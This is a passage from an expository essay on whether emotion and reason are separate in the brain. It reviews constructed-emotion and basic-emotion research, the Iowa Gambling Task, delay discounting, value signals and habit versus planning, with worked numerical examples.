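| Exertion | 2% | 80% | 80% |
| Neither | 68% | 19% | 2% |

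Before the exam, the products are 0.18 for fear, 0.016 for exertion and 0.0136 for neither. They add up to 0.2096, so the probability of fear is 0.18 ÷ 0.2096, or 86%. On the stairs, the products are 0.006, 0.64 and 0.0038, so the probability of exertion is more than 98% and that of fear is about 1%. The heartbeat and the likelihoods are the same in both places. A racing heart is more likely with exertion than with fear, but fear is the more probable cause before the exam because the student is sitting still and has something to dread.

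The example treats the student's racing heart as a given, but under the theory, it may be racing because her brain expected a threat and prepared her body for it. Her brain would then be partly explaining a signal that it produced. Barrett also thinks the brain builds a concept to suit the occasion, such as the particular fear of a chemistry exam after a night without sleep, so the theory doesn't require it to store a short list of categories with a percentage beside each.

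### Scans of five emotions

If each emotion had its own place in the brain, brain scans should show it. Researchers had proposed four pairings: fear with the amygdala, disgust with the anterior insula, anger with the orbitofrontal cortex (just above the eyes) and sadness with the anterior cingulate cortex (on the inner surface of the frontal lobe). Lindquist, Barrett and colleagues tested all four by combining 240 comparisons from 91 studies published between 1993 and 2007. In each comparison, researchers measured healthy adults' brain activity while they either felt anger, sadness, fear, disgust or happiness or perceived it in someone else, then subtracted their activity in a neutral condition.

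A region would count as the seat of fear if it were active whenever people felt fear and inactive during the other four emotions studied. No region came close to meeting this standard for any emotion. Every region active for one emotion was also active for at least one other. The amygdala was more consistently active than the rest of the brain when people perceived fear in others, but the same spots were about as likely to respond to other emotions. It was not more consistently active when people felt fear themselves, though it was when they felt disgust. The orbitofrontal cortex was linked more consistently to feeling disgust than to anger. Other regions active during emotions help with memory, language and attention.

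The method improved on most earlier reviews, which counted every peak of activity that a study reported. According to Lindquist's *Supplementary Materials*, that practice let a study with 15 peaks for sadness count more than twice as much as one with 6. Her team counted comparisons instead of peaks and gave larger studies more weight.

The team admitted that the comparison between the theories was uneven. The idea that each emotion has its own region makes a precise prediction that is easy to refute. Their own theory predicts only that several regions will take part in several emotions, which many results would satisfy. Van Heijst and colleagues add that basic emotion theorists have since given up looking for single regions. The meta-analysis is therefore good evidence against fear being located in any one region, but weak evidence against a fear circuit made of small groups of cells in several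 places. *The neurobiological basis of affect is consistent with psychological construction theory* (2022) reports a more direct test. Researchers scanned people while they felt emotions such as anger and happiness, then checked eight points where the theories' predictions differed. They found large differences between individuals and a basis common to all the emotions, and concluded in favor of construction.

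### Two hundred studies of the body

*Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations* (Siegel, Sands and colleagues, 2018) looked for similar patterns in the body by combining 202 laboratory studies that had measured heart rate, breathing, sweating and other bodily functions controlled by the autonomic nervous system. A bodily fingerprint for anger could vary somewhat, as long as it was recognizable and differed from the pattern for fear. Real fingerprints also vary, with pressure and moisture, but still identify one person.

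The researchers did not find such fingerprints. About 59% of the bodily measures rose on average during emotion, but the pattern of increases did not clearly distinguish one emotion from another. Studies of the same emotion also disagreed. For 54% of the effects, a moderate or large share of the variation between studies was not due to chance. How researchers induced the emotion, such as by showing a film or asking people to imagine a scene, explained little of this variation.

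Siegel and colleagues think the variation in bodily responses is part of what emotion is. The body prepares for action, and people do different things when they are angry. A man who shouts needs more oxygen than one who sits and seethes. Barrett adds in *Variation is the norm* that the finding does not mean emotions are illusions or bodily responses are random.

Some defenders of the fingerprint theory reply that laboratory emotions are too mild for the patterns to appear. That may be true, but it makes their theory harder to test. Narrower categories of emotion give the theory better support. Van Heijst and colleagues report that studies have found distinctive bodily patterns for subtypes such as anger that makes a person withdraw. This finding is compatible with both theories, since people who are about to do the same thing need similar support from their bodies. In *Dynamic autonomic nervous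 system states arise during emotions and manifest in basal physiology*, researchers showed healthy older adults short videos meant to produce five emotions. The bodily states they detected occurred more often in some emotion trials than in others, but everyone saw the videos in the same order, so tiredness may have contributed to the differences.

### Programs that recognize emotions

Comparing one brain region at a time can miss patterns spread across the brain. Some researchers therefore train classifiers, programs that learn from labeled examples to tell categories apart. Philip Kragel and Kevin LaBar (2015) scanned people while films and music made them feel emotions such as fear, anger, sadness and amusement. Their classifier identified the emotion from brain activity more often than chance. In *A Bayesian Model of Category-Specific Emotional Brain Responses*, Wager and colleagues (2015)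 pooled 148 imaging studies covering five emotions. Their model matched 66% of the studies to the correct emotion, compared with about 20% for random guessing.

These results seem to contradict the meta-analyses, but the patterns that separated the emotions covered many brain systems, including ones for attention and memory. In 2017 Elizabeth Clark-Polner, Timothy Johnson and Barrett, who was also one of Wager's coauthors, argued that such a pattern is a statistical summary of varied episodes, and that no single episode has to match it.

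To see how this could happen, suppose a brain has six areas. Every episode of anger activates two of areas 1 to 3 and one of areas 4 to 6, and every episode of fear activates one of areas 1 to 3 and two of areas 4 to 6. A classifier can sort the episodes perfectly by checking which group has more active areas. Yet no area is active in every episode of anger, and each area is active in some episodes of both emotions. If all combinations are equally common, the average pattern for anger has areas 1 to 3 active two-thirds of the time and areas 4 to 6 active one-third of the time. No single episode can match that average, because each area is either active or not. An angry episode can also overlap more with a fearful episode than with another angry one. For example, an angry episode that activates areas 1, 2 and 4 shares only area 2 with one that activates 2, 3 and 5, but it shares areas 1 and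 4 with a fearful episode that activates 1, 4 and 5.

The reply refutes the idea that anger is one fixed brain state, but the episodes of anger in the example still share a physical pattern, because areas 1 to 3 are always more active than areas 4 to 6. A basic emotion theorist could fairly call that pattern a more abstract fingerprint.

Another constructionist objection concerns the labels. In *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain*, Azari, Westlin and colleagues (2020), including Kragel, point out that researchers usually begin with categories such as anger and then choose films or music that bring out the most typical cases, so the classifier never has to discover the categories. When the team let programs group data from the brain, the body and people's reports without any labels, the groups did not reliably match the emotion words.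 This is a serious problem for using classifiers to show that the categories come from nature. It is less damaging to the claim that the categories are physically real, since a program sorting photographs without labels might group them by lighting instead of by species, and cats and dogs would still differ.

### Circuits for rage and fear

The best evidence for basic emotion theory comes from other animals. Its supporters hold that evolution gave mammals a small set of distinct emotions, each with its own mechanism for dealing with a recurring problem. Jaak Panksepp, in *Affective Neuroscience* (1998), listed seven systems, for seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic at separation, and play. When researchers pass a weak current through certain sites below the cortex, a calm cat may hiss and attack, or a rat may flee. Animals also learn to press a lever to switch some currents off and others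 on. Panksepp inferred from this that the current makes them feel something, and thought these basic feelings did not need the cortex. MacLean's hamsters, which played without a neocortex, fit that view.

Constructionists answer that the current activates a circuit for an action rather than an emotion. Lindquist and colleagues note that animals attack when they hunt, mate, protect their young and defend themselves, and that only some of these attacks resemble anger. A threatened rat may freeze, avoid the place or kick bedding toward the danger, and it can still avoid the place and kick bedding without its amygdala. A circuit for attack is not the same as a circuit for anger if one emotion can produce many actions and one action can accompany many emotions.

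David Anderson and Ralph Adolphs (2014) proposed a test that partly answers this objection. They treat an emotion as an internal state that causes behavior, and they leave open whether the animal consciously feels it. Such a state should vary in strength, be positive or negative, outlast its trigger and affect behavior in more than one situation. A simple reflex, such as a blink, has few of these properties. In 2015 Prabhat Kunwar, Anderson and colleagues used light to activate one type of neuron in the hypothalamus of mice. The mice showed different defensive behaviors depending on how strongly the light stimulated the cells, and the effects continued after the light went off. The mice also learned to avoid the place where the cells had been stimulated.

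A circuit for freezing alone would not produce all of these effects. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a small set of cells can put an animal into a general defensive state, and the animal does not seem to need a learned concept of fear for this. But this state changes what the animal learns and where it goes, so it is already involved in what people usually call cognition. And if Panksepp's whole list is right, the brain has seven emotional mechanisms instead of one emotion part. One of them, the seeking system, drives exploration and curiosity, which an account of reason would be expected to include.

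### An offer of peace

Van Heijst and colleagues tried to reconcile the two theories in 2023. They sorted the research using the biologist Nikolaas Tinbergen's four questions about behavior: how it works, how it develops, what it is good for and how it evolved. They concluded that basic emotion theory deals with emotion, which they define as the body's regulatory response to an event, while Barrett's theory deals with feeling, the mental representation of the resulting changes in the body. Basic emotion theory would then explain a hiker's leap and pounding heart, and Barrett's theory would explain her sense of fright.

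Barrett, Atzil and colleagues (2025), in *The Theory of Constructed Emotion*, rejected the offer to reconcile the two theories, which they called "intrinsically irreconcilable". They said that splitting emotion into objective bodily states and subjective feelings misrepresents their theory. On their account, the prediction that shapes the hiker's fright also speeds up her heart, so one process has to explain both.

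In their reply, *Beyond Right and Wrong*, van Heijst, Ploeger and Kret (2025) declined to argue about who was right and repeated their definitions. They suggested studying smaller components, such as a smile. Drawing back the lips seems to work as a gesture of appeasement in several primate species, including humans, even though people smile with many different feelings. The plan is sensible, and both camps could use it. But definitions cannot settle whether the bodily response in fear has a common pattern, and the theories make opposite predictions about that. The division that van Heijst and colleagues propose separates a bodily response from the experience of it, much as LeDoux and Pine's did, but neither division separates emotion from reason.

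### Does construction rule out separation?

The view that emotions are constructed may seem to imply that emotion cannot be separate from cognition. Seth Duncan and Barrett defended a version of this conclusion in *Affect is a form of cognition* (2007). Psychologists have traditionally used "cognition" for any process that transforms, stores or uses information from the senses. Duncan and Barrett argue that affect meets this definition. For example, brain areas that represent the state of the body alter the activity of visual areas, and so help determine what a person sees. They also argue that people need affect for normal consciousness, memory and fluent speech. They conclude that although people experience a real difference between feeling and thinking, the difference does not correspond to a division in the brain.

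Part of this argument depends on how broadly "cognition" is defined. Winkielman, Inzlicht and Harmon-Jones use the word only for processes that represent and judge, which would exclude affect. Even under the broad definition, one form of cognition can be separable from others. Vision is a form of cognition, and people who go blind can still reason. The argument therefore has to rest on the evidence that affect and other processes influence each other, and influence is a matter of degree. *Using the theory of constructed emotion to inform the study of cognition-emotion interactions* goes further and equates how people feel with how they think because each changes with the other. But two things can change together without being the same, as the heart and lungs do.

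The theory rules out a mechanism that produces only emotions, but its ingredients may still be separate from one another. Lindquist and colleagues compare them to the ingredients of a recipe. A baker can keep flour and yeast in separate jars, even though nobody can take the flour out of a finished loaf. Their 2012 model had no emotion part, but it had something like a feeling part and a thinking part. One ingredient was core affect, the brain's representation of bodily changes that people sometimes feel as pleasant or unpleasant, which they linked to a network that includes the amygdala and insula. Two other ingredients, conceptualization and attention, had their own networks, although the ventromedial prefrontal cortex served both core affect and conceptualization.

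Barrett has since removed that remnant. She and Lida write that, in the current theory, emotions do not come from categorizing affect. The brain computes pleasantness and arousal as features while making sense of its signals, so affect is no longer an ingredient. Other writers still use the older version. *A two-tier model of abduction* (2025) divides the theory into core affect and categorization, and *Putting Emotional Memories in Context* (2026) counts affective sensations among the basic features.

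Interoception remains a distinct source of information. Signals from the organs have their own nerves, as signals from the ears do, and can be changed without changing a person's beliefs. Suppose the student takes a beta blocker, a drug that slows the heart, and her brain makes no allowance for it. The likelihood of a steady heart is 40% for fear, 20% for exertion and 98% for neither, so the probability of fear falls from 86% to 15%, although she knows no more about the exam than before. News that the exam has been postponed would instead change the prior while her heart was still racing. The inputs are separable in the interventional sense, but her fear cannot be divided into a share for each. The racing heart raised the probability of fear from 30% to 86% in the exam hall and left it at about 1% on the stairs, so its contribution depends on what she already expected.

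Interoception is not a separate emotion part of the brain either. It supplies hunger, breathlessness and the sense of a full stomach, and the anterior insula responds to several of these without any emotion. According to Lindquist and colleagues, people can lose normal signals from the body and still have affective feelings if earlier experience has taught the brain what such states are like. Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, thinks Barrett gives interoception too much weight. He defines emotions as states produced by rewards and punishments, which set the goals that an animal acts to reach. On his view, a theory of emotion has to begin with what the animal values, and the state of its body is secondary.

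## How feelings and forecasts are combined into one value

An animal that values both food and safety sometimes has to give up one to get the other, so it needs a way to compare them. Many neuroscientists now think that feelings, memories and forecasts all contribute to an estimate of what each option is worth, and that the brain chooses by comparing these estimates. In the traditional account of human choice, by contrast, passion and reason pull in opposite directions and the stronger wins. On the newer view, the woman with two job offers has one estimate of what the job is worth to her, and both her gloom about the office and her sums about the salary change it.

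### Four decks of cards

Antonio Damasio studied patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), a region low in the middle of the frontal lobe. According to *Brain Neural Underpinnings of Interoception and Decision-Making in Alzheimer's Disease*, these patients keep average intelligence and memory but make decisions against their long-term interests. Damasio proposed in 1994 that they lack somatic markers, which are feelings that experience has attached to predicted outcomes. A man who once lost his savings to a charming stranger might feel his stomach sink at the next charming offer, and that feeling would warn him. According to *Unconscious knowledge*, Damasio's group holds that the vmPFC stores these links between facts and bodily states. The brain can often recreate the state without involving the body, through what they call the "as-if body loop".

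His group designed the Iowa Gambling Task to measure the patients' problem. A player receives $2,000 in play money and picks cards one at a time from four decks, without knowing that the game ends after 100 cards. Every card pays something, but some also carry a penalty. Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, give the payoffs:

| | Decks A and B | Decks C and D |
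|---|---|---|
| Gain on each card | $100 | $50 |
| Total penalties per 10 cards | $1,250 | $250 |
| Net result per 10 cards | −$250 | +$250 |

In a 1997 experiment, the group stopped the game at intervals to ask players what they knew, and measured skin conductance throughout. Healthy players began to sweat before reaching for a bad deck and to prefer the good decks, apparently before they could say which decks were good. On average they had a hunch by about card 50 and could explain the game by about card 80. Patients with vmPFC damage never developed the anticipatory sweating. They kept choosing badly, including several who had worked out which decks were bad.

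Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that the original questions were too vague to reveal what healthy players knew. They asked 20 students to rate each deck, estimate its average result, and name the one deck they would keep. Another 20 students got the original questions. From the first check, after 20 cards, most of the students who answered the detailed questions could identify a deck that had given them good results so far. They reported the better strategy more reliably than they followed it. Almost everyone who chose well could give figures that justified the choice. One player seemed to choose well without such figures, but gave a sound explanation in words.

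This removes the best-known reason for thinking that bodily feelings guide people before they know anything. Maia and McClelland also point out that the 1997 data from the earliest stage of the game were not statistically significant. Tomb and colleagues (2002) changed the decks so that the good ones had larger wins and losses, and players then sweated more before choosing the good decks. Sweating might therefore reflect uncertainty about the next card rather than a warning about it.

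Bechara and colleagues answered that their hypothesis concerns whether an emotional signal is present, regardless of what the player knows. *Emotion, rationality, and decision-making* similarly objects that critics tend to assume somatic markers must be unconscious or must replace reasoning. Bechara's group also asked why, if sweating merely results from knowing which decks are bad, the patients who knew this did not sweat. Maia and McClelland suggest that the patients' brain damage may have cut the paths from knowledge to both sweating and action.

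They also offer a simpler account of the patients' choices. One of the bad decks pays $100 on each of its first nine cards with no penalty, so a player who sticks with it is $900 ahead before the tenth card brings a $1,250 loss. To do well, the player has to give up a deck that used to be good. Researchers call this reversal learning, and people with vmPFC damage have trouble with it even in much simpler tasks. Fellows and Farah tested the idea by reordering the cards so that the bad decks no longer looked good at first. Patients with vmPFC damage then did about as well as healthy people. If they lacked a signal needed for all risky choices, they should have failed this version too.

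Bechara and colleagues replied that abandoning a deck requires a "stop" signal, and that this signal is a somatic marker. Maia and McClelland (2005) objected that the vmPFC connects directly to the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that helps select actions, so the signal would not need to pass through the body. The as-if loop does not need the body either, which protects the hypothesis from this objection but makes it hard to distinguish a somatic marker from any other signal about value.

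The patients who knew the bad decks and chose them anyway remain a striking result under either explanation. They could report facts about the options, but those facts no longer controlled what they did. The damage does not seem to have released a passion that reason normally restrains, because the patients in Fellows and Farah's study, who had damage to the same region, played well when the bad decks did not look good at first. (Damage to this region also alters some moral judgments.)

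### Twenty dollars now or forty in a month

Choosing between money now and more money later looks much more like a contest between passion and reason. In 2004 Samuel McClure and colleagues reported brain scans that seemed to show one. They started from a formula that economists use for impatience, in which V is what an amount of money A is worth to someone who must wait D days for it:

V = A if the money comes today

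V = β × δᴰ × A if it comes later

The number β, between 0 and 1, reduces the value of every delayed reward by the same proportion. The number δ, slightly less than 1, reduces it a little more for each day of waiting. McClure's team proposed that the two numbers describe two systems in the brain: an impulsive limbic system that gives extra weight to immediate rewards, and the lateral prefrontal cortex, on the outer side of the frontal lobe, which weighs rewards more evenly over time.

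Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher used a formula with no separate term for immediate rewards:

V = A / (1 + kD)

Here k measures a person's impatience. Suppose a man with k = 0.05 per day can have $20 now or $40 in 30 days. The later payment is worth 40 ÷ (1 + 0.05 × 30), or $16, to him, so he takes the $20. If both payments are delayed by another 30 days, the $20 is worth 20 ÷ 2.5, or $8, and the $40 is worth 40 ÷ 4, or $10. Now he prefers to wait for the $40, although the payments are still 30 days apart.

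The first formula gives the same choices. If β is 0.5 and δ is 0.9926, then δ³⁰ is about 0.8, and $40 in 30 days is worth 0.5 × 0.8 × 40, again $16. Delaying both payments makes them worth $8 and about $12.80, so he waits for the $40. His choices in these cases cannot show whether he has one valuation system or two, but the theories predict different activity in the brain regions that respond to reward. In the table below, the one-signal prediction assumes activity follows the combined value of the two options.

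| Offer | Values at k = 0.05 | He chooses | If the regions respond mainly to immediacy | If the regions track value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 today or $40 in 30 days | $20 and $16 | $20 today | Strong activity | Activity matching $36 |
| $20 today or $60 in 30 days | $20 and $24 | $60 later | About as strong | More activity, matching $44 |
| $20 in 30 days or $40 in 60 days | $8 and $10 | $40 later | Weak activity | Less activity, matching $18 |

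McClure's team mostly compared offers like the first and third. Fourteen people chose between amounts from $5 to $40, available between the day of the scan and six weeks later, and each actually received one of their choices. When one option was available that day, there was more activity in the ventral striatum, the medial parts of the prefrontal cortex and the posterior cingulate cortex (toward the back of the brain's inner surface). Lateral prefrontal and parietal areas were active for every choice, and more so for difficult ones. When people chose to wait instead of taking money that day, this second group of areas was more active than the first.

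Both theories predict the main result, since money today is also worth more to the person choosing. The team tried to remove the effect of value by applying a constant discount of 7.5% a week, and still found the result. But a constant rate leaves out the special appeal of money today, which is what needed explaining. At that rate, $20 in 30 days is worth between $14 and $15, but the man in the example values it at $8, so much of the real difference in value could have stayed in the data.

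Kable and Glimcher (2007), in *The Neural Correlates of Subjective Value During Intertemporal Choice*, ran a test closer to the first two rows. The immediate offer was always $20, while the later payment varied. They estimated k from each person's choices, then looked for brain activity that rose and fell with the value of the later payment. They found it most clearly in the ventral striatum, the medial prefrontal cortex and the posterior cingulate cortex. McClure's team had attributed these regions to the impulsive system, yet their activity tracked the value of money that people would not receive for weeks or months. This activity also fell more steeply with delay in people who made more impatient choices.

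Later experiments mostly favor a single value signal. *Pubertal testosterone correlates with adolescent impatience and dorsal striatal activity* reports that part of the ventral striatum was more active when adolescents chose the larger, later reward, and that no region was more active when they chose the smaller, earlier one. An impulsive system should show the opposite pattern, but the result fits a single value signal if people wait only when they find the later reward especially valuable. *Delay discounting without decision-making* is the one exception. Its participants judged rewards without choosing between them, and activity in the medial prefrontal cortex and the striatum did not differ between a 10-day delay and a 100-day delay, much as McClure's theory predicts. The paper raises the possibility that participants ignored the length of the delay because they had no choice to make.

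The two-system reading still has followers, and *Framing as a mechanism to overcome the temptation of bad habits* (2025) presents it as the starting point for brain research on temptation. Researchers who accept a single value signal still have to explain why the lateral prefrontal cortex is active in so many of these choices. *Interindividual Variability in Functional Connectivity as Long-Term Correlate of Temporal Discounting* found that both of McClure's systems were positively coupled with the network attributed to the single signal, a pattern that did not suggest the two systems oppose each other. The paper favors a model with separate processes for evaluating the options, exercising self-control and imagining the future.

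### Self-control that changes the value

Todd Hare, Colin Camerer and Antonio Rangel (2009) found evidence that the lateral prefrontal cortex can influence choices without opposing the value signal. They scanned 37 people who said they were dieting. The dieters rated foods for taste and for health, then chose between each food and a neutral one. About half regularly turned down tasty but unhealthy foods, while the rest chose mostly by taste.

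In both groups, activity in the vmPFC rose and fell with how much the person wanted the food. It reflected both taste and health in the successful dieters, but only taste in the others. Part of the left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex was more active when people exercised self-control, and the scans suggested that it influenced the vmPFC through an intermediate region. The team concluded that self-control works by changing the value signal.

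Suppose a dieter rates cake +2 for taste and −2 for health, and an apple +1 for taste and +2 for health. If only taste counts, the cake has a value of 2 and the apple 1, so she takes the cake. If health counts equally, the ratings add up to 0 for the cake and 3 for the apple. By the time she acts, she wants the apple more, so she doesn't need a second system to stop her from taking the cake.

The study compared people who already differed in self-control, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, and the link between the two brain regions was only a correlation. Experiments that interfere with the brain give stronger evidence. In *The right temporoparietal junction enables delay of gratification*, researchers used magnetic pulses to disrupt an area where the temporal and parietal lobes meet. They concluded that this area helps people wait by interacting with value signals in the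 striatum to strengthen their focus on their own future. This area, too, looks more like an input to valuation than a rival to it, although it is a different region from the one in Hare's study.

Self-control may sometimes work by brute restraint instead, as when a dieter still badly wants the cake but keeps herself from eating it. Hare's experiment shows only that such restraint isn't needed to explain every successful refusal.

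### One scale for money, food and faces

Economists have long assumed that people compare options on a single scale because, as *Representations of Value in the Brain* explains, choices can be consistent only if options fall into a single order of preference. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea has no best option. If the brain uses one scale, it should represent the value of very different things in the same way, as a shop prices bread and shoes in the same currency.

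A good deal of evidence suggests that something like this happens. Vikram Chib and colleagues found one region of the vmPFC that tracked how much people would pay for snacks, trinkets and money, according to *Mapping the Neural Basis of Neuroeconomics with Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* adds smells, tastes, attractive faces and natural scenes to the list. In one study it describes, people traded money for a look at attractive faces, and activity in the back part of the region followed each person's exchange rate between the two.

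In 2013 Oscar Bartra, Joseph McGuire and Kable combined 206 brain-imaging studies of value. Activity in the vmPFC and the front of the ventral striatum mostly rose with value, for money and for more basic rewards such as food, both when people were choosing and when they received the outcome. Activity in the anterior insula, the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex and some other regions rose for both very good and very bad outcomes, so these regions may be tracking arousal or importance. *Neural Substrates of Food Valuation and Its Relationship With BMI* is one of many later studies that took their map of regions from this analysis.

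The brain regions that track value, including the shared one, also have other roles. In *Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category*, a study of 18 people, activity in the vmPFC tracked only value, but activity in the ventral striatum also tracked how important a cue was, whether good or bad. Acikalin, Gorgolewski and Poldrack (2017) analyzed 466 experiments in *A Coordinate-Based Meta-Analysis of Overlaps in Regional Specialization and Functional Connectivity* and found that the central vmPFC also belongs to the default mode network, a set of regions that become more active when people rest, remember or imagine.

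Newton-Fenner, Hewitt and colleagues (2023), in *Economic value in the Brain*, warn that combining results from very different tasks can distort the list of brain regions linked to value. They limited their analysis to one kind of auction. A person bids for an item, the experimenter draws a price at random, and the person buys at that price if the bid is at least as high. Because the bid doesn't set the price, the person does best by bidding exactly what the item is worth to them.

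### Choosing without values

Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv (2021) doubt that the brain puts options on a common scale, except perhaps in special cases. They think an animal may instead directly learn what to do in each situation (a policy). It could also use a rule of thumb that compares options without assigning each one a value. An observer could still describe the animal's choices in terms of values, much as an engineer can describe a thermostat as preferring 20 degrees.

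The man choosing between $20 now and $40 in 30 days shows how hard it is to tell the two ideas apart. Under Kable and Glimcher's formula, he waits only if 40 ÷ (1 + 0.05 × 30) is greater than 20. Since 1 + 0.05 × 30 is 2.5, this is the same as waiting only if the later amount is more than 2.5 times the amount available now. $40 is only twice $20, so he takes the $20. The ratio rule agrees with the formula for every 30-day wait that starts today, but someone who follows it never works out what $40 in a month is worth.

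It is also hard to tell from brain scans whether people value each option as a whole or compare the options one feature at a time. *Neural reward system reflects individual value comparison strategy in cost-benefit decisions* (2024) compared models of these two strategies. In choices about delayed money, where the second strategy means comparing the amounts and then the delays, the two models' estimates of how strongly people preferred one option had an average correlation of 0.66. Brain activity that seems to follow a difference in overall value could therefore partly reflect separate comparisons of amounts and delays.

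Recordings from single neurons are harder for Hayden and Niv to explain away. *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* describes experiments in which monkeys chose between juices. In the orbitofrontal cortex, which overlaps with the vmPFC, some neurons tracked the value of one juice on offer, others tracked the value of the chosen juice, and a third group tracked the identity of the chosen juice. Electrical stimulation of the area biased or disrupted the choices. Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022) argue in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* that the area helps compare the values and does not merely register the result.

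Switching off the orbitofrontal cortex does not always change choices. *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* reports that rats chose as before when researchers silenced the inner part of the region. According to *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making*, experiments that damaged or silenced the orbitofrontal cortex have given conflicting results, and researchers have also found value signals in the medial prefrontal cortex, the striatum and the thalamus. Interfering with those regions can change choices too. If the brain does use a common scale for value, that scale probably isn't confined to one region.

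The values may not exist in finished form before the choice, either. In *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making* (2024), people's choices fitted values that they revised as they went along better than the ratings they had given earlier. Activity in the vmPFC also followed the revised values. Hayden and Niv's criticism applies most strongly to a picture of the brain as a price list. It applies less to a process that forms a rough value for the options at hand, which is also closer to what Barrett thinks the brain does with emotions. (Whether the brain looks up a stored value or works out a new one is a further question.)

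### A decision recorded across the brain

Most of these studies examined regions that the researchers already suspected were involved. The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration between many research groups, instead recorded from nearly the whole brain while mice made one kind of decision. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) reports the results from 139 mice in 12 laboratories, recorded with 699 probes covering 279 brain areas.

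Mice turned a wheel to move a striped patch from the left or right of a screen to the center. A correct turn earned water, and a wrong one brought a burst of noise and a short wait. For long runs of trials, the patch appeared on one side 80% of the time. On some trials it was invisible, so the mice had only their expectations to guide them. They earned water on 58.7% of those trials, clearly better than chance, though a mouse that always knew the likelier side could have approached 80%. When the patch was visible, they also leaned toward the likelier side, so they were combining what they saw with what they expected.

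Signals about the patch appeared first in the visual system and involved relatively few neurons. Signals about the coming choice were far more widespread. In the tenth of a second before the wheel moved, about 4% of all neurons fired differently for left and right choices, even after the researchers allowed for what the mouse had seen and expected. The strongest of these signals were in the midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum, which theories of decision-making have often left out. After the choice, the researchers could tell from activity in almost any region whether the mouse had earned water.

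This counts against the idea that a small center in the brain collects all the inputs and selects the action. Meshulam and colleagues conclude that their data rule out any model in which only a limited set of systems carries out the behavior. They caution that the reward signals may largely reflect licking, because in many regions the activity after a reward rose and fell about 10 times a second, in step with the tongue.

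The map is less informative about value, because the mice were judging where a patch was rather than deciding between water and food, so the task never required a common scale. A signal can also reach regions that played no part in computing it. The laboratory recorded activity without silencing regions one at a time, so we can't tell from the recordings which regions the mice needed in order to choose.

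### How separate inputs can produce one choice

A mouse can turn a wheel only one way at a time, so its brain has to do some integration whether or not it computes a value. The inputs could still be separate in every sense defined earlier. An experimenter could change the belief of the man in the example about the size of the later payment without changing his belief about the delay, and different circuits might represent the size and the delay.

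*Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* reports that neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex respond less to a smell that predicts juice after an animal has drunk its fill of that juice. The animal has learned nothing new about which juice follows the smell, but the smell is worth less to it now that it is full. The state of its body and its knowledge of what the smell predicts are separate inputs to that value.

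But nobody can divide the resulting value into a share for each input, just as nobody could divide the student's fear before her exam. Removing the 30-day wait raises the value of the $40 payment from $16 to $40, a gain of $24, but it raises the value of a $20 payment from $8 to $20, a gain of $12. The effect of the delay depends on the size of the payment, so nobody could account for impatience by subtracting the same amount from every option.

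Feelings can enter the calculation in the same way. Giordano and colleagues (2002) found that people addicted to heroin discounted future money more steeply while they were craving the drug than after they had received treatment. If craving raised the man's k from 0.05 to 0.1, the $40 in 30 days would be worth $10 to him instead of $16. Craving would then affect his valuation of every delayed option, including those unrelated to drugs. Treating the craving would make him more patient, so the feeling is separable in the interventional sense. But it changes how he compares everything else, rather than being a separate influence weighed against his reasoning.

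The inputs to valuation also don't divide neatly into emotion and reason, even if they come from separate sources. A dieter's judgment that cake is unhealthy comes from knowledge, but it affects her choice only because she cares about her health. Picturing the future sounds like reasoning, but it may help people wait partly because the imagined reward is pleasant.

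## Habit and planning as two ways of computing value

A brain can find the value of an option by looking up how rewarding that option has been in the past, or by working out what choosing it now will probably lead to. Suppose a man has eaten lunch at the same café for years and hears that its new cook is terrible. If he relies on the stored value, he will still go there for lunch, because he has not yet had a bad meal there. If he works out the value again using what he heard about the cook, he will go somewhere else.

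Researchers call control "model-free" when it uses stored values and "model-based" when it calculates values afresh. The "model" is the person's knowledge of what leads to what. Many theories hold that two systems compete to control behavior, but this one is unusually precise because it gives each system an equation. It might look like an update of the old contrast between passion and reason, with habit in place of passion and planning in place of reason.

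### Rats that keep pressing

Psychologists first distinguished habit from planning in animals. A rat learns to press a lever for food, and then an experimenter makes the food less valuable, either by feeding the rat until it is full or by pairing the food with illness. When the rat next encounters the lever, it stops pressing if it has had little training, but often presses anyway if it has had a lot. Psychologists call the latter behavior a habit.

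Different brain regions seem to support the two kinds of behavior. *Beyond dichotomies in reinforcement learning* (Collins and Cockburn, 2020) reviews work in rats that links planning to the prelimbic part of the prefrontal cortex and habit to the neighboring infralimbic part. When researchers silenced the infralimbic part in heavily trained rats, the rats went back to pressing only for food they wanted. The striatum has a similar division. Damage to its dorsolateral part stops habits from forming but leaves rats able to expect particular outcomes. This is much better evidence for separate mechanisms than anyone has found for emotion and reason as a whole.

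### The two equations

Let Q be the estimated value of an action. After each action, a model-free learner compares its estimate with what actually happened. The difference is called the prediction error, δ:

δ = r + γ × Q(next action) − Q(chosen action)

new Q(chosen action) = Q(chosen action) + α × δ

Here r is the reward, γ is the discount factor, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The learner stores one number for each action in each situation, but no record of what the action leads to. Since the 1990s, neuroscientists have proposed that the brain chemical dopamine signals this error (Jensen 2023, *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*).

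A model-based planner calculates the value when it needs to choose:

Q(action) = R + γ × [P₁ × V₁ + P₂ × V₂ + …]

R is the immediate reward the planner expects, P₁ is the probability that the action leads to situation 1, and V₁ is the value of the best action available there. To find V₁, the planner may have to apply the same formula again, one step further ahead. With two actions at each step and two possible results of each, planning 10 steps ahead produces more than a million branches. Stored values take little computation by comparison, but they are slow to reflect news about a cook.

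### A win that points both ways

A laboratory game called the two-step task can distinguish the two methods in people. A player first chooses between two symbols, A and B. Symbol A leads to a pink screen 70% of the time and a blue screen 30% of the time, and symbol B does the reverse. Each screen offers two more symbols, each with its own chance of paying out, and these chances drift slowly during the game.

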